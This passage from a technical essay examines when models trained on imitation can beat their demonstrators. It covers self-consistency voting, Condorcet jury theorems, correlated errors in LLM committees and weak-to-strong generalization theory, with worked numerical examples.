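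Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution directly. The base model's answers became much too short, because every additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than 1, which favours short texts. A sound derivation of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, and a model is far more likely than that to write "I don't know". Karan and Du's algorithm did not shorten its answers, and Talwar and colleagues say such samplers avoid the problem because they fail to reach the power distribution. The training worked on a version of the same model that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions, raising accuracy to 78.4%, compared with 75.4% at low temperature. On a third, weaker model, it gained only two points over low temperature. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports a more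 favourable result for a similar kind of training, which recovered 11.6 of the 12.4 points that a sampler gained by using 16 candidates, with only one generation per question.

A third option is to vote on final answers and ignore how the model reached them. Suppose a model can produce six solutions to a mathematics problem whose correct answer is 12:

| How the solution begins | Final answer | Probability |
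|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 10 | 0.14 |
| Algebra | 12 | 0.13 |
| Algebra | 12 | 0.13 |
| Diagram | 15 | 0.30 |
| Trial and error | 12 | 0.15 |
| Trial and error | 12 | 0.15 |

Choosing the most likely step each time leads to algebra, which has a total probability of 0.40, and then to the answer 10. The most probable complete solution is the diagram, which gives 15. But solutions that reach 12 have a combined probability of 0.56, so a vote on final answers selects 12, the correct answer.

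Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced this kind of vote for language models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They sampled 40 solutions to each question and returned the most common final answer. With this method, Google's PaLM model correctly answered 74.4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, up from 56.5% when it used the most likely token at each step. When they weighted each vote by the probability of the whole solution, accuracy was only 59.9%. Sampling already produces solutions in rough proportion to their probability, so this weighting counts the probability twice, much as the power distribution does with $\alpha = 2$. Adjusting the weights for length brought accuracy back to 74.1%.

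Adding probabilities together is right in the mathematics problem, where five solutions that end in 12 all receive the same reward, but a mistake in the chess example, where five knight moves that share a first letter may range from excellent to disastrous. A vote works best when it groups outputs that deserve the same reward and separates those that don't. There is no obvious way to do this for an essay, because hardly any two samples match, and Wang and colleagues restrict their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers.

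These experiments compare a language model with itself under different settings. So do Zhang and colleagues' own tests on questions about Wikipedia passages, in which lower temperatures improved several models' scores. The results support the idea that a model's more probable answers tend to be better. None of the experiments measured the performance of the people who wrote the training text, so they don't show that the models beat their demonstrators.

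### Does the model only beat an inconsistent demonstrator?

A chess player's lapses lower his average score, so a model that never lapses can score higher without understanding anything about chess that he doesn't. One could therefore object that the model has beaten only an inconsistent version of its demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues partly invite this objection by suggesting that a player rated 1000 may be much like a player rated 1500 with added noise.

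For Proposition 3 the objection is correct. The demonstrator's favourite answer is always right, so he would do as well as the model if he never slipped. A stricter standard would compare the model with consistent versions of the demonstrators, each of whom always gives his own favourite answer:

$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(\hat f_{\max}) > \max_i R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f_{i,\max})$$

Under the idealised assumptions, a model trained on a single demonstrator can never meet this standard, because at temperature 0 it behaves identically to the consistent version of that demonstrator.

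With several demonstrators, the model can meet it easily. In the example with L, C and R, the consistent version of one demonstrator always answers L and that of the other always answers R, so both score 0, while the model at temperature 0 scores 1. Consistency would make these demonstrators worse because they are right only when they depart from their usual answers. The model can also beat demonstrators who are already consistent. Suppose three people never change their answers and each is wrong on a different third of the questions. Two of them are right on every question, so the model at temperature 0 is always right, while each person scores two thirds.

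The two explanations are hard to separate in real data. We can identify a person's favourite answer only if he faces the same situation many times, and most positions from the middle of a chess game occur just once in Zhang and colleagues' records. When their model improves on the recorded play in such a position, we cannot tell from the data whether it has removed one player's lapses or combined the judgement of many players.

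## How accurate and how independent the demonstrators must be

A vote among demonstrators beats the best of them if they are accurate enough and tend to get different questions wrong. How accurate and independent they must be depends on whether they give numbers, choose between two options, or pick from a long list.

### Numerical answers

For numbers the condition is exact. Let $a$ be the correct answer, $a_1, \dots, a_k$ the demonstrators' guesses and $\bar a$ the average guess. Then

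$$(a-\bar a)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a-a_i)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a_i-\bar a)^2$$

The squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance. To see why, we can write each error $a-a_i$ as $(a-\bar a)-(a_i-\bar a)$, where $\bar a$ is the average guess. When we square this and average over the demonstrators, the cross terms cancel because deviations from an average sum to zero.

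The identity goes back to Krogh and Vedelsby's *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), which is about committees of neural networks. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it for weighted averages too, so the identity covers demonstrators who supply unequal shares of the data.

The average guess therefore beats the best demonstrator exactly when the spread is larger than the gap between the demonstrators' average squared error and the best demonstrator's squared error. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and three people guess. In each row of the table, the best guess is 104, with a squared error of 16.

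| Guesses | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 104, 112 | 86.7 | 82.7 | 4 |
| 104, 108, 112 | 74.7 | 10.7 | 64 |
| 90, 104, 130 | 338.7 | 274.7 | 64 |

In the first row the gap is 70.7 and the spread exceeds it, so the average guess of 102 beats the best person. In the second row everyone guesses too high and the spread is much smaller than the gap, so the average does worse than the best person. The third row has more than three times the spread of the first, but the extra disagreement comes from one person guessing much worse, and the average again does worse than the best person. Disagreement alone is therefore a poor sign that averaging will help. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) notes that the spread does not depend on the correct answer, so anyone can measure it from the guesses, whereas measuring the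 gap requires knowing that answer.

The identity also holds on average over many questions. Suppose that each person's errors average out to zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two people's errors have correlation $c$. The mean squared error of the average guess is then

$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

If the demonstrators' errors are independent, the average squared error of their pooled answer shrinks towards zero as the pool grows, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.25, it never falls below a quarter of one person's, however many people take part.

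A model trained with cross-entropy mixes people's guesses instead of averaging them, so it could not answer 102 in the first example, whereas a model trained to minimise squared error would.

Probability forecasts are numbers too, so the identity also applies to them. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses it for forecasts of yes-or-no events, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) derives similar decompositions for many other measures of error. A majority vote scored only as right or wrong has no such guarantee. If three people independently answer a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, their majority is correct only 35% of the time.

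### Two possible answers

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when a majority vote helps, in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes as the first and simplest result of its kind. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, lists its assumptions. There are two options, every voter picks exactly one, all voters are equally accurate, each is right more often than not, and they err independently. For an odd number $n$ of voters with accuracy $p$, the majority is right with probability

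$$P_n = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

which adds up the chances that just over half of the voters are right, that one more than this is right, and so on. Condorcet's theorem is that $P_n$ rises with $n$ and approaches 1. For voters who are right less than half the time, the same formula falls towards 0.

| Accuracy of each voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
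| 70% | 78% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 45% | 43% | 37% | 16% |

Condorcet's theorem counts one vote per person, but an imitator may see the same person answer the same question many times. At temperature 0 the imitator already removes a single demonstrator's occasional lapses, so the theorem's formula applies only to mistakes that repetition does not remove. The formula describes demonstrators who always give the same answer to the same question and who get questions wrong independently of one another.

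Even an ideal pool of this kind will often look divided. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. A narrow result is still weaker evidence than a clear one. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. An imitator's probabilities preserve the margin of the vote, which is lost if we see only its answer at temperature 0.

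### Unequal skill

A majority vote among voters of different skill can be more accurate than every one of them, but only if the best voter is not too far ahead of the rest. If three independent voters are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time, the majority is right 82.6% of the time. If they are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, well below the best voter.

To find the dividing line, let the best voter have accuracy $p$ and the other two accuracy $q$. The majority overrules the best voter only when both of the others disagree with him. It corrects a mistake of his with probability $(1-p)q^2$ and replaces a right answer of his with a wrong one with probability $p(1-q)^2$. The vote therefore beats him when

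$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2 > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A voter who is right with probability $q$ has odds of $q/(1-q)$ of being right. For a voter who is right 70% of the time, the odds are 2.33, and their square, 5.4, exceeds the odds of 4 for a voter who is right 80% of the time. For a voter at 60%, the odds are 1.5, and their square, 2.25, is far below the odds of 9 for a voter at 90%.

More voters can make up for low skill. A majority of 41 independent people who are each right 60% of the time is right about 90% of the time. But as Karge notes, when skill varies, enlarging the group does not always help. Adding two voters at 60% to one at 90% lowers the majority's accuracy by almost 11 percentage points. Weighting votes to reflect each voter's accuracy would avoid this loss, but an imitator trained on unnamed sources has no record of who is accurate.

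### Shared mistakes

Condorcet's independence assumption is harder to satisfy. People learn from the same books, copy one another and fall for the same tricks, so they often get the same questions wrong.

With very many voters, the majority vote on a question is almost certain to be right if most voters tend to get that question right, and almost certain to be wrong otherwise. The vote's accuracy is therefore the share of questions that most voters get right, which can differ greatly from the voters' average accuracy.

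Suppose each voter is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 67.5%. On any given question, the voters err independently.

| Number of voters | Score of the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 3 | 69.9% |
| 11 | 68.3% |
| 101 | 57.8% |
| Very many | 50% |

A small group gains a little accuracy because adding voters helps on the easy questions more than it hurts on the hard ones. A large group already gets nearly all the easy questions right, so adding voters mostly makes it worse on the hard ones. Raising voters' accuracy on the hard half from 45% to 55% would raise their average accuracy by only five points, but a very large group would then be right on nearly every question.

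Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that there is a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence, both of which Condorcet assumed. The example shows one form of it. On any single question the voters are independent, but on half the questions they are not competent. Across all the questions they are right more often than not, but they are no longer independent, because one voter's mistake suggests that the question is hard and that others have got it wrong too.

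The harm from dependence varies with its source. Karge describes a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader, such as a popular textbook, with probability $\pi$ and otherwise uses their own judgement. If the leader and the voters all have accuracy $p$, Karge shows that the correlation between any two votes is $\pi^2$. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability $p(1-\pi)$, so a very large group is still right only if this is above one half. For $p = 0.7$, that means $\pi$ must be below about 0.286, or the correlation below 0.082. If $\pi$ rises from just below this limit to just above it, a very large group goes from always being right to being right only when the leader is, which is 70% of the time and no better than a single voter.

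Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a model in which the damage grows gradually. They developed it for committees of language models, but the mathematics applies to any voters. On each question, voter $j$ has a hidden score

$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

where $U$ is the same for all voters and $\xi_j$ belongs to voter $j$ alone. Both are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. We can think of $U$ as how easy the question is for the whole group. A voter errs when his score falls below a cutoff, which the model sets so that each voter is right with probability $\alpha$. The number $\rho$ is the latent correlation, meaning the correlation between two voters' hidden scores. With infinitely many voters and $\alpha$ above one half, the group's error rate is

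$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The formula gives the share of questions on which most voters are wrong. The voters' separate terms $\xi_j$ cancel out in a large group, so the majority errs exactly when the shared term $\sqrt{\rho}\,U$ falls below the cutoff.

Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time, and so errs on 30% of questions. The error rate of an infinite group is then as follows:

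| Latent correlation | Error of an infinite group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 22.9% |
| 0.75 | 27.2% |

With a latent correlation of 0.25, the combined vote still makes almost half as many errors as a single voter. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining these votes would do better, because the votes don't contain the information needed to correct the remaining errors.

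In this model, a very large group always does better than its members, as long as each voter is right more than half the time and the correlation is below 1. This is optimistic, since the example with 90% and 45% shows that it isn't true in general. The model assumes that difficulty is normally distributed, which rules out a large block of questions that slightly more than half the voters get wrong.

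### How strongly real errors coincide

Turkmen and colleagues constructed 8,366 true-or-false statements from medical exam questions and asked 12 language models to judge them. The average latent correlation between models was 0.55. It was about 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same family, such as OpenAI's, and about 0.4 to 0.5 between families. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the average was 0.90.

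They also searched for the best committees. On the medical statements, the best one had five members and a decision rule fitted to examples with known answers, and it erred 16.3% of the time. The most accurate single model erred about 17% of the time, so the committee gained very little over its best member. A committee of the five most accurate models erred 17.0% of the time. Four of those five models were from OpenAI, and these four tended to fail on the same statements.

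In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Between openly available models from different families, the estimated correlation between errors averaged 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that did not. They calculate that, for judges with 80% accuracy, most of the measured correlations would leave even an infinite committee with between 21% and 90% of a single judge's error.

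Asking the same model repeatedly helped even less. The median latent correlation between a model's own repeated answers was 1.00, and a vote among three of them reduced the loss (Li and Hai's penalty for errors) by an average of only 0.001. A hundred demonstrators who all learned from one source might similarly be little more useful than one.

Errors can also be more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones. Li and Hai prove that, in their model, unanimous approval can then be a warning sign. Suppose a sound proposal typically wins the approval of 80% of a large committee, while a flawed one usually fails but occasionally wins everyone's approval. A unanimous vote then suggests that the proposal is flawed, because sound proposals almost never receive one.

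They then tested whether measuring the correlations between judges helps a committee choose how many approvals to require. They estimated the judges' accuracy and correlations on half of the items and measured the loss from errors on the other half. The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 with a simple majority. It was 52.50 when the required number took into account how often each judge errs and how much loss each kind of error causes, and 50.77 when it also took the correlations into account. Most of the improvement therefore came from moving away from the simple majority, and an imitator sampling at temperature 0 cannot make that change.

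All of these voters were language models. Neither experiment measured the correlations among the people who write training text, which could be higher or lower.

### Many possible answers

With more than two options, the right answer only needs a higher average probability than any single wrong answer, so its probability can be low if the demonstrators' mistakes are spread across enough different wrong answers.

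Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 4 is an extreme case in which the inputs fall into $k$ separate groups, one for each demonstrator. Each demonstrator always gives a best answer on their own group and picks uniformly at random from all possible answers on the others. The demonstrators all answer every kind of question equally often, so on any input one of them knows the answer and the other $k-1$ guess.

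Let $m$ be the number of possible answers, and suppose that one of them is right. The mixture assigns the right answer a probability of

$$\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{m}$$

and each wrong answer a probability of only $\frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{m}$. With five demonstrators and 20 answers, these are 0.24 and 0.04. If the test draws equally on all five groups, each demonstrator is right 24% of the time, and so is the imitator at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the imitator is always right.

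The mixture has the same form as the single noisy demonstrator in Proposition 3, with a guessing rate of $(k-1)/k$. Proposition 4 also requires the test to include inputs from at least two groups. If all the inputs come from one group, that group's specialist gets a perfect score, which the model cannot beat.

The result depends on how the others guess. Suppose that one demonstrator knows the answer, and that the other $k-1$ on average give the right answer with probability $c$ and some particular wrong answer with probability $w$. The right answer then wins if

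$$\frac{1 + (k-1)c}{k} > \frac{(k-1)w}{k}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad w - c < \frac{1}{k-1}$$

The same must hold for every wrong answer. Uniform guessers satisfy the condition for any $k$, because they make every answer equally likely and $w - c$ is zero, but real guessers may not. With five demonstrators, the limit on $w - c$ is 0.25. If the four who don't know give the right answer 20% of the time and a tempting wrong one 40% of the time, the right answer wins by 0.36 to 0.32. If they give the wrong one 50% of the time instead, the wrong answer wins by 0.40 to 0.36.

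The limit on shared preference for a wrong answer shrinks quickly as the pool grows. If only one of 101 demonstrators knows the answer, the other 100 can outvote the expert with a shared preference of just over one percentage point for some wrong answer. The proposition seems most impressive when a single expert prevails over a large ignorant crowd, but that is also where it is fragile.

Such narrow wins also require a lot of data. If 100 of the 101 demonstrators guess uniformly among 20 answers, the right answer has a probability of 0.059 and each wrong one 0.050. An imitator that only counted answers would need about 1,100 recorded answers to that question before the right answer's expected lead over a given wrong answer equalled one standard error.

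If $s$ of the demonstrators know the answer, the limit on $w - c$ rises from $1/(k-1)$ to $s/(k-s)$. The limit is 0.25 when 20 of 100 demonstrators know the answer, the same as when one of five does. The result depends on the share of demonstrators who know the answer and on how much the others' mistakes coincide.

The right option's lead over its strongest rival also matters when voters copy an opinion leader. Karge presents a jury theorem for any number of options, in which voters may differ in skill and approve several options at once. Suppose the voters' own judgements, averaged over all voters, favour the right option over every other by at least $\Delta$. A large enough group then almost certainly finds the right option if the probability of copying the leader is less than $\Delta/(1+\Delta)$. The guarantee is much weaker for smaller groups. With 100 voters, five options, a margin of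 0.3, a 10% chance of copying and a leader who is right half the time, the theorem guarantees only a 48% chance of success, although the true chance may be much higher.

### Two experiments with artificial demonstrators

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of independent errors in a small simulation. Each input is a list of 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the task is to assign it to one of ten classes. A table of weights gives each class a score for the input, and the class with the highest score is correct. Each of five demonstrators uses a separate copy of the table, with random errors of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every weight. The researchers generated 10,000 examples, picked a demonstrator at random to label each example, and trained a linear model, which also scores the classes with a table of weights.

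The model beat the best demonstrator when $\sigma$ was large and the temperature was low. Each of these demonstrators always gives the same answer to the same input, so the model must have benefited from the differences between demonstrators, not merely from removing random lapses.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the diversity of the demonstrators. But a larger $\sigma$ also makes each demonstrator less accurate, so the simulation does not show how much of the result comes from their disagreement and how much from their being easier to beat. The model's form may have helped too, since a single table of weights cannot reproduce all the quirks of five different tables.

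Abreu and colleagues varied the number of demonstrators while keeping their accuracy fixed. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, an open database, and used a language model to replace the names of people, places and other entities with invented ones. The resulting network contained about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, none of which the model under test could have encountered before.

Each simulated demonstrator received its own version of this network. Each fact in that version was correct with a fixed probability, independently of the other demonstrators. Otherwise, another entity of the same type replaced one of the two that the fact connects. A person might therefore be linked to the wrong country, but never to an occupation in place of a country. Each demonstrator then wrote short paragraphs, each giving its version of the facts about one entity.

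Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, on 10 million of these paragraphs and asked it to complete facts such as a person's place of death. With 100 demonstrators who each had 20% of the facts right, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at temperature 0.

A simple calculation shows why the number of demonstrators matters. Suppose each is right 20% of the time, no two ever make the same mistake, and ties are broken at random. With three demonstrators, the vote is right only 23% of the time, because usually at most one of them is right, and a single right answer ties with the two wrong ones. With ten, the vote is right 65% of the time. With 100, about 20 agree on the right answer while each wrong answer has one supporter, so the vote is practically always right. The errors that remained in the experiment therefore probably come more from imperfect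 learning than from the vote.

The experiment confirms that the mechanism works in a real language model, but the errors in it are about as favourable to the mechanism as errors can be. Abreu and colleagues warn that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. If 20 demonstrators know a fact and 80 don't, the vote fails when more than 20 of those 80 believe the same wrong thing.

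## When the learner cannot reproduce its demonstrators' errors

A vote needs several answers to the same question, but most inputs in real training data occur only once. If a chess position appears in only one game, an unrestricted learner would copy the move played there, even if it was a blunder. A real model uses the same parameters for every input, so copying one odd answer also changes its answers to similar inputs. In effect, it averages the demonstrators' answers across similar inputs, and it can beat the demonstrators if their mistakes cancel in this average.

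### Averaging across inputs

Least squares is the simplest case. Suppose the correct answer to each question is a weighted sum of $d$ known numbers, such as the size and age of a house, with unknown weights. A labeller answers $n$ questions once each, with independent random errors that have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A linear model then chooses the weights that minimise the squared difference from these answers. The labeller's expected squared error is $\sigma^2$, while the model's is about

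$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $d = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the model's error is 0.01 and the labeller's is 1.

The labeller's $n$ errors form a vector whose expected squared length is $n\sigma^2$. The model has only $d$ weights, so its predictions can fit the errors in only $d$ of the $n$ directions. Independent errors are spread evenly over all directions on average, so the predictions contain $d\sigma^2$ of the expected total, or $\sigma^2 d/n$ per question. (For new questions this is a good approximation when $n$ is much larger than $d$.) The model with 10 weights does about as well as an average of 100 answers to every question would, although it has seen only one answer to each.

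This works only if the model can represent the truth. A linear model of a curved relationship stays wrong however many answers it is trained on. The errors must also not follow a pattern that the model can fit. If the labeller overvalues every house with a garden by £20,000 and the model has a weight for gardens, the model will do the same, and more data will only make it copy the mistake more exactly. Averaging across inputs requires errors on different inputs to be independent, whereas a vote on a single input requires different people's errors to be independent.

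For a linear model with unlimited data, one identity covers both kinds of error. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $f_t$ the labeller's answers and $f_s$ the fitted model. If the truth lies within the model's reach,

$$\mathbb{E}[(f_s - f^*)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(f_t - f^*)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(f_t - f_s)^2]$$

The model's error equals the labeller's error minus the *misfit*, which is the part of the labeller's answers that the model fails to reproduce. When the errors are random, the misfit includes all of the labeller's error. The garden mistake produces no misfit, so the model keeps it. *Trust Functions* (2026) credits Charikar and colleagues (2024) with explaining such learners' gains by their misfit. A model too crude to express the truth also has a misfit, so misfit alone is not a good sign.

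A model trained with cross-entropy also needs a low sampling temperature, because at temperature 1 it makes random errors about as often as the labeller does.

### An experiment with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They worked at OpenAI and used small language models in place of the people. First they trained a small model on correct answers to some task, which made it the teacher. The teacher then labelled new examples, and a larger model, the student, trained on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. They measured success by the share of the gap that the student recovered:

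$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Here the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

The student beat its teacher in almost every setting. On 22 sets of language questions, such as judging the sentiment of a text, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the teacher was very weak, and the largest students often recovered over 50%. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but more than 40% in some pairs where teacher and student were similar in size. On predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

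Random lapses cannot explain the gains in chess, because the teacher gave its moves at temperature 0. The students beat a consistent demonstrator, which an unrestricted learner with unlimited data could not do. But the students had already trained on a vast amount of human writing, which probably included questions much like those in the tests. A student may therefore have beaten its teacher by drawing on better demonstrators in that writing, which would not count as transcendence. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tried to reduce it with an experiment on images. The student in that experiment had previously trained only on unlabelled images, and it still did much better than the older image classifier that labelled its examples.

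### Mistakes that conflict with nearby answers

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that a student often can't copy its teacher's mistakes without also getting similar inputs wrong. In their setup, the teacher labels some inputs and skips others. They call it *pseudolabel correction* when the student is more accurate than the teacher on the inputs the teacher labelled, and *coverage expansion* when the student also does well on those the teacher skipped.

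Every input has a neighbourhood of similar inputs, such as the paraphrases of a text. A student is robust at an input if it gives the same answer to all its neighbours. Consider the labelled inputs that share one correct answer, and let $B$ be those the teacher got right and $A$ those it got wrong. *Expansion* with constants $c$ and $q$ means that

$$P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B)$$

for every set $U$ within $B$ that makes up more than a share $q$ of it, where $\mathcal{N}(U)$ contains all the neighbours of $U$. With $c = 0.85$, for example, a set containing 80% of the correctly labelled inputs has neighbours among more than 68% of the mislabelled ones. Lang and colleagues require this only of sets that correspond to something the student could learn.

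Suppose the teacher mislabels a share $\alpha$ of these inputs. The student is right on a share $s$ of the inputs in $B$ and a share $t$ of those in $A$. Its true error is $(1-\alpha)(1-s) + \alpha(1-t)$, and it disagrees with the teacher on at least $(1-\alpha)(1-s) + \alpha t$ of the inputs. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{true error} \le \text{disagreement} + \alpha(1 - 2t)$$

If the student is robust everywhere, it must also be right on the neighbours of every input in $B$ that it gets right, so $t$ is at least $cs$. The conditions of the theorem ensure that $s$ is at least 3/4, which turns $1 - 2t$ into $1 - \frac{3}{2}c$. For students that are not robust everywhere, the full bound adds a penalty:

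$$\text{true error} \le \text{disagreement} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,P(\text{not robust})$$

A student that copies every mistake never disagrees with the teacher, but it must then give different answers to neighbouring inputs, which increases the last term. A second theorem gives a similar bound on the error on skipped inputs, if they have enough neighbours among both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled inputs.

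Lang and colleagues tested their theory on film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", labeled it negative if it used "horrible" more often, and left the rest unlabeled. The student was a linear classifier applied to the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The table gives the worst results of five training runs, and the bounds come from a tighter version of the theorem.

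| Reviews | Teacher's error | Estimated $c$ | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly separates the case where the student improved on the teacher from the case where it did not, although two cases are weak evidence. On the reviews the teacher skipped, the student got 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones wrong, which is much better than guessing.

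Whether the student can outperform its teacher depends on how it represents texts. A classifier that only counts words could put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It would then match the teacher perfectly and learn nothing more.

### Students that could copy every mistake

A student may outperform its teacher even if it can reproduce all the teacher's mistakes. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study linear classifiers with far more features than training examples. One hidden direction among the features determines the correct label, and it stands out more in the student's features than in the teacher's. The teacher learns from $n$ correct labels, too few for it to do much better than guessing. It then labels $m$ new examples, where $m$ is much larger than $n$,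 and the student uses the smallest weights that reproduce all these labels, right or wrong.

As $n$ grows, the student's error tends to either zero or one half. It succeeds if $m$ exceeds a certain power of $n$, and this threshold is higher when the true direction stands out less in the teacher's features. Each of the teacher's labels contains a faint trace of the truth, and the traces add up over many labels. The rest of what the teacher learned is spread thinly over a great many features, so it has little effect on the student's answers to new questions. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of truth to noise in the student's score, its accuracy is

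$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\lambda$$

which is 53% for $\lambda = 0.1$, 75% for $\lambda = 1$ and 97% for $\lambda = 10$.

The theorem also sets an upper limit on $m$, so more data from a flawed teacher helps only up to a point. Wu and Sahai expect the student to start imitating the teacher's mistakes once it has many more labels than features, or if the wrong directions that the teacher relies on are fairly prominent in the student's own features.

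Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify three ways a student can beat its teacher. The first appears in ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty that shrinks the weights towards zero. The teacher fits noisy labels, and the student fits the teacher's predictions on fresh inputs. The trained teacher's errors are a fixed linear function of the input, so a student with no penalty and more examples than weights copies them exactly. A penalty makes the student shrink the teacher's weights, which removes some of the noise but also some of the truth. Moniri and Hassani prove that the student can beat the teacher only if the teacher's own penalty was smaller than the best value, $\sigma^2 d/n_t$, where $n_t$ is the number of the teacher's examples.

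Suppose there are 500 weights whose squares sum to about 1, the noise variance is 1, and teacher and student have 2,000 examples each. A teacher without a penalty then has a squared error of 0.333, not counting the noise in the test labels. (The approximation $\sigma^2 d/n$ gives only 0.25, because $n$ is not much larger than $d$.) Moniri and Hassani's formulas give the following errors for the student:

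| Student's penalty | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.263 |
| 0.75 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.377 |

A penalty of 0.25 is close to the best the student can do. With that penalty, the teacher itself would have reached an error of 0.236, so the student removes only part of the error the teacher could have avoided. A student with fewer examples than weights also loses part of the true signal. It can beat its teacher only if its penalty lies between two limits, and for some teachers no penalty is enough.

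The other two mechanisms depend on the student's pretraining. In the second, pretraining has given the student a direction close to the truth, and its penalty is smaller in that direction. If the direction is close enough, the student can beat even a teacher with the best possible penalty. In the third, the task has an easy part specific to it and a hard part common to many tasks. For example, a conversation in a new language requires vocabulary, the easy part, and logical reasoning, the hard part. The teacher learns only the easy part. The student has the hard part from pretraining and learns the easy part from the teacher, but it may forget the hard part if it trains on the teacher's labels for too long.

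Later theory describes the possible gains and their limits more precisely. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks whose first layer is random and fixed. In the best case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. With other targets or lengths of training, the improvement is smaller or disappears. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) concludes that a student can filter out a teacher's random variation, but that whatever the teacher is structurally unable to express limits how well the student can perform. In the model of *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student's advantage is that it learns the teacher's task while keeping its skills at other tasks, which is different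 from beating the teacher at the teacher's own task.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity as its teacher, no regularization penalty and no limit on training time. The student can still outperform the teacher if it has too few examples to copy the teacher exactly. But having few examples also limits how much of the true function it learns. If inputs vary equally in all directions, a student with $m$ examples for $d$ weights learns, on average, a fraction $m/d$ of the teacher's error and the same fraction of the true function. It then outperforms the teacher only if the teacher does worse than a model that always outputs zero. To outperform a good teacher, the student needs inputs that vary most in the directions the true function depends on.

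### Learning the teacher's mistakes

One objection to all of these results is that a sufficiently powerful student can also learn the teacher's systematic errors, and training rewards it for doing so. Burns and colleagues accept that with unlimited data their students would imitate their teachers perfectly and recover none of the performance gap.

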